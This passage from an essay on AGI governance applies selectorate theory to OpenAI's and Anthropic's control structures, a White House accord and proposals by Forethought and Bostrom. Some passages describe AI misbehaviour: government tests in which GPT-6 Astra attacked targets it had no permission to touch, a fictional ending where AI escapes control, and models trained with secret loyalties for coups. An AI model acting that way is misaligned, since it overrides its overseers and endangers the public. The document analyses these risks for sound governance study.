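Language models are also unreliable substitutes for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve models with published results from human experiments. In a game where players contribute to a shared pool, eight of eleven models initially contributed about as much as people, but none of the models matched people at the end. Swapping the order of two actions in the instructions lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage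 points. Bin Tareaf concludes that such simulations currently support only exploratory claims.

Ali's results can therefore help researchers choose what to test on human committees, but not predict what human keyholders would do. The results are more direct evidence about how language models behave, which would matter if keyholders let AI agents negotiate for them. Even that evidence is limited, because the same model played all three roles and knew every payoff in advance, while real keyholders might use different models and hide what they want.

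## Evidence from AI companies, governments and published proposals

Nobody has yet put a group of keyholders in charge of an AGI. But AI companies already have boards, trusts and holders of special shares who decide who runs them, and these are closer to a real keyholder group than a committee of students is. A company's documents usually show who can formally remove the chief executive, but they may not show whose support the chief executive needs in practice. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days after most of the company's employees threatened to leave.

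### OpenAI's directors and employees

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (2023), the board accused him of not being consistently candid with the directors. Four of the six directors formed the majority that removed him. The other two were Altman himself and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

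Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and supplied the company's computing power, offered the employees jobs. Neither they nor Microsoft had a vote on the board. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

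The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and found that it was within the board's discretion. But the directors could not run OpenAI without its engineers and computers, so the real winning coalition included people the formal rules left out. Microsoft's offer also removed the fear of exclusion that the loyalty norm depends on, because employees who left OpenAI could work at Microsoft instead.

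The employees' motives are hard to know. They were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many also trusted Altman or thought the board had explained its decision badly. Selectorate theory fits the financial motive better than the others, but the letter is consistent with all of them.

The crisis showed that a coalition can be much larger than the formal rules suggest and still exclude the public. The employees' influence depended on their being hard to replace. If AI had been able to do their work, their letter would have had little effect, though Microsoft could still have withheld its computers.

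OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. According to its announcement *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. At the time of the change, the foundation owned about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The foundation planned to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI.

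Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they largely supervised themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can intervene if the foundation neglects its purpose, but the public cannot vote out its directors. The public may therefore share in the gains from the foundation's stake but has almost no control. The people in charge choose how to spend the money, as a generous ruler in the formal model chooses how to spend the surplus.

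### Who can replace whom at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divided control between two small groups before going public. It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the five classes of stock, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds details about the employees' class.

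| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five seats for trustees | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters |
| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters only |
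| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The board has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. The founders' 50.1 per cent is enough to elect the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven founders can decide. If no majority of founders agrees, the share follows the votes of the Class A holders. Public investors gain real influence only in that case, so the founders have a good reason to settle their disagreements in private.

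The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the directors it elects could. If dismissal took four of the board's seven votes, he would keep his job with the support of the three directors elected by the founders and one of the four elected by the trust. This resembles the blocking rule in the formal model, where a leader can survive with fewer supporters than a challenger would need. Unlike the model's leader, Amodei answers to a board whose members can lose their seats, since the trust could replace the one director who protected him. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of them could start that process.

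The trustees have no outside electorate. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when Richard Fontaine joined. A comment under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a report that Anthropic's executives picked the first five. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents as a way to let them weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders. In selectorate terms, this rule blocks the easiest kind of private payment, but friendship, prestige or a wish to be reappointed could still influence the trustees.

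A formal majority also matters only if the trust uses it. Anthropic announced in 2026 that Vas Narasimhan's arrival had given the trust's appointees a majority of the board. One of those appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the seat was still empty on 7 October, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break most ties.

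It is less clear who can change these rules. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes the original arrangement, in which a large enough majority of stockholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch found the voting thresholds in the company's charter, but all of its earlier concerns remained in some form. By October 2026, loops could not find the stockholder override in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

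In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the share-sale filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Amodei most needs the support of at least three fellow founders and enough of the staff. Anthropic's employees would then have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees used in 2023 when they threatened to leave.

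The special share held by Anthropic's founders disappears once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms. Shareholders could therefore replace only about a third of the seats they elect at a time. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share is gone. In effect, control would pass from the seven founders to the five trustees.

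None of this is multi-key control. The filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management, and Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that they do not approve individual decisions about what Claude may do. They choose some of the directors who supervise the people making those decisions. A director who wanted to misuse an AGI would risk losing her job afterwards but would not need anyone else's approval beforehand.

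Anthropic's founders own roughly a tenth of the company. Each one's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of those shares, and the company has put about 5 per cent of its equity, worth about $70 billion at that price, into a fund for public benefit. These promises suggest that some people with enough money will give a great deal away, as assumed in the earlier argument about satisfied keyholders. But the special share lets the founders keep control even after giving away nearly all their wealth, so the pledges are not evidence of whether people will also give up power.

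Suppliers are another group without votes. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, but they have no votes for most of that stake and may have none at all. A chief executive who lost his computing suppliers' cooperation would be in trouble even if his board supported him.

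### The White House accord

Governments could widen the group that AI companies must satisfy, but so far the American government has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

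The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, likewise describes its terms as voluntary. They cover four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
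- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor assesses both.
- An independent committee of the board reads the audit reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

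Officials and the signatories met again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. Nobody outside the companies could yet judge whether the controls worked.

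Other parts of the government have more power to compel companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI and is due to report around the start of February 2027.

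The accord does not enlarge anyone's winning coalition. The companies hire the auditors, the board committees consist of existing directors, and no outsider gains the power to remove a chief executive or veto a use of AI. The four layers also do not address who should benefit. They could still help indirectly, because monitoring designed to catch a model breaking into other computers might also catch a director using the model in secret, provided the auditors can see the director's use as well as the customers'.

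### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

Selectorate theory predicts that a leader with a small coalition will favour benefits she can withhold, and AI companies already withhold some. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The public version refuses advanced requests of this kind. OpenAI can therefore grant or withhold access to the full version, as a government can with an import licence.

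OpenAI's reason is safety. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified the model as its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest on its scale. Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute support the concern. The Next Web (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the institute switched off OpenAI's safeguards and ran simulations with an early version of the model. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had requested on targets it had no permission to touch, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

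A careful company that cared about everyone would restrict such a tool, but so would one that wanted to reward its friends, so the restriction alone is hardly evidence for either motive. Favouritism would be more plausible if OpenAI admitted investors and political allies but refused equally qualified critics, or if it also restricted harmless features. It would be less plausible if OpenAI published its criteria, explained refusals and widened access as defences improved. OpenAI has said that it plans to expand access through a programme called Daybreak.

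People without access to Astra can also benefit from it. If a tester uses it to find a flaw in widely used software and the software's maker repairs the flaw, everyone who installs the repair is safer. In the terms used earlier, the tool is a private or club good and the repair is a public good.

A less scrupulous leader could still misuse the restriction, because a company that can decide person by person who may use a dangerous capability can use the same system to reward loyalty. If seven keyholders were in charge, it would matter who drew up the list of permitted users and whether anyone outside the group could see it.

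### A project run by several governments

Some proposals would replace corporate control with government control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that the first AGI project grows so powerful that it becomes a world government in practice. The project's board would decide which rules the AGI follows. If the AGI improved itself very quickly, the board might be able to overpower every other institution.

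Forethought considers a private company a poor candidate for such a role because corporate rules were never meant to govern political power. The chief executive might collude with the board and the largest shareholders, outwit them, or simply ignore them once the AGI worked. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders would be in charge. (At Anthropic, the founders and trustees hold that position instead, and they are an even smaller group.)

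Forethought therefore leans towards a project led by several democratic governments, under a temporary agreement that they would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. It describes its work as in progress, holds these views weakly, and does not claim that such a project would be best overall.

Each government's representative would answer to leaders who need voters' support. In the formal model, this broader base mattered more than a larger number of keys. If one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought adds that most of the gain in representation comes from the first expansion beyond a single ruler. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from there to the whole world multiplies it by less than a hundred.

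The voting rules could undo much of this. Forethought wants each country to have a fixed number of votes, roughly in line with its size. If votes followed population instead, a country could use AGI to create millions of digital citizens and take control. With one vote per country, each of about 100 small states would have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. But weighted votes can make the winning coalition smaller than the number of member countries suggests. If five countries held 40, 20, 15, 15 and 10 per cent of the votes, two could form a simple majority and three a two-thirds majority.

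A government-led project can also escape voters' control. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a few leaders in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. If a few ministers ran an AGI project in similar secrecy, they would be keyholders whom voters could not effectively hold to account.

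Forethought wants countries outside the project to receive major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty. This is partly because a country that feared domination might steal the AGI, cut corners on safety in a race to build its own, or attack. Such promises may not outlast the threat that motivates them, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of elites who fear revolt. A working AGI of their own would protect these countries better than promises would.

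### Shares for investors around the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to one or more companies whose shares people everywhere could buy. Foreign governments, pension funds and charities could invest too, perhaps with a 20 per cent limit for any one country. Each company's home government would regulate it but promise not to seize it. Powerful people who owned shares would then have a personal reason to defend property rights, and rival states would have less reason to race to build AGI.

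He argues that this would be fairer than a project owned by one country, and compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If Americans owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient for the world would be one minus their fraction of the world's population, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for stock ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures are very high, but taxes on the company's profits would spread some of the gains further.

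The comparison is more informative about gains than about control. Bostrom allows for several classes of shares, with, for illustration, 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, though he would ideally like votes to be widely spread as well. If 0.1 per cent of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 0.1 per cent would have slightly more than half of the votes. The company could then have millions of owners, but its director would have to satisfy only a few of them.

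Anthropic's listing is a partial test of the idea, since Bostrom thinks present arrangements are already close to his model. After the sale, far more people could profit from the company's success, but they could not outvote the founders or the trust, so the winning coalition stayed almost the same.

Selectorate theory helps explain one advantage of wide shareholding. A company normally pays the same dividend on every share of a class, so a director cannot use dividends to reward only the shareholders who back her. Among shareholders, a dividend therefore works like a public good. People who own no shares are still left out, and Bostrom accepts that the populations of poorer countries would have very little influence per person, but he argues that they would probably have even less in a project run by one government or a private company. Charities and national funds could also buy shares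 on their behalf.

Bostrom expects shareholders' interests other than profit to matter more than they would in an ordinary company, because AGI could change so much of their lives. A pension fund's millions of members would suffer if the AGI company polluted the air or caused an accident, so the fund might vote against a profitable but dangerous plan. This is a new form of Olson's encompassing interest, but it would affect the company's decision only if the fund had enough votes.

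The two proposals differ mainly over which institution would keep its authority once AGI exists. Bostrom relies on property law and Forethought on democratic government, in both cases because the institution is old and well tested. Either could fail if the people who controlled the AGI no longer needed courts, police or tax officials to cooperate with them.

### A shut-off that needs several signatures

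Bostrom also briefly mentions a scheme closer to multi-key control. Several parties could hold keys to a mechanism that remotely disables the AGI's hardware, and *n* of the *m* keyholders would have to sign to activate it. He suggests this as one way for other governments to protect themselves if the host country broke its promises.

These keys would stop the AGI, whereas the keys in the hypothetical project authorise its use, so the threshold has the opposite effect. To keep the system running, a director would need the loyalty of *m* − *n* + 1 holders, enough to prevent *n* from signing. With seven holders, she needs three loyal holders if the threshold is five, but six if the threshold is two. A shut-off that is easier to trigger therefore gives the director a larger coalition to satisfy, although it also lets a couple of holders demand private favours for leaving the system on. These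 are inferences, as Bostrom does not analyse the voting.

The mechanism would protect outsiders only if keyholders were willing to use it. Bostrom's wider plan encourages governments to own shares in the company, and a government that earned large profits from an AGI would hesitate to switch it off even if outsiders were suffering. A project might therefore give some keys to parties who receive none of the profits, and let voters or legislatures choose those parties. Even then, like the vetoes in Ali's experiments, a shut-off could block a bad plan but could not make anyone adopt a good one.

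### Scenarios with a small group in control

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes a committee of government officials and company leaders that oversees a leading AI project. In one of its two endings, the AI escapes human control. In the other, the committee ends up directing superintelligent systems and could probably use them to keep itself in power.

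In that second ending, the committee does not seize power, and the United States holds its 2028 election. Basic incomes and foreign aid end poverty, and many diseases become curable. But inequality grows enormously, and even the richest investors have less power than the tiny group that controls the AI. The public receives a great deal, although it has little power to insist on it. The formal model predicts a similar result when public goods become very cheap or keyholders have all they want.

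The outcome is fictional, so it is not evidence that a real committee would behave this way, but it shows what a good result might depend on. By that point in the story, few people outside the committee could have stopped it, so everyone else's freedom depended largely on its members' restraint and their ability to check one another.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* is more pessimistic about incentives. It describes three ways a few people could take power. They could replace officials with loyal machines, train a model to be secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve everyone, or keep exclusive access to the strongest AI abilities in planning, persuasion and cyber attack. Forethought recommends auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several independent groups access to the most powerful systems.

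A secret loyalty would be especially dangerous in a five-of-seven project. A keyholder with access to training could build a system that required five approvals in every test but later obeyed him alone. The other six would then have no more control over it than the public. Even selfish keyholders therefore have a reason to let outside experts inspect the system, which would also protect the public. A small group might accept this safeguard more readily than it would give up its control over benefits. As with *AI 2027*, this argument is based on reasoning about motives, because nobody has observed such a coup.

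### Surveys of researchers and the public

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 73 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that authoritarian rulers might use AI to control their people, and about 71 per cent were as concerned that AI might worsen inequality by benefiting some individuals disproportionately. The answers show how concerned respondents were, not how likely they thought these outcomes were, and the survey had no question about small boards with formal control.

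Public opinion also matters if keyholders are to answer to voters. Forethought cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, only 31 per cent agreed. Forethought uses this difference to argue for a coalition of democracies instead of a worldwide vote. But 31 per cent is still a large minority, and voters could press a project that depended on them to hand its keys to one person.

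Nobody appears to have asked the public directly whether it would trust seven people with an AGI, or whether choosing those people would matter more to it than a guaranteed share of the gains.
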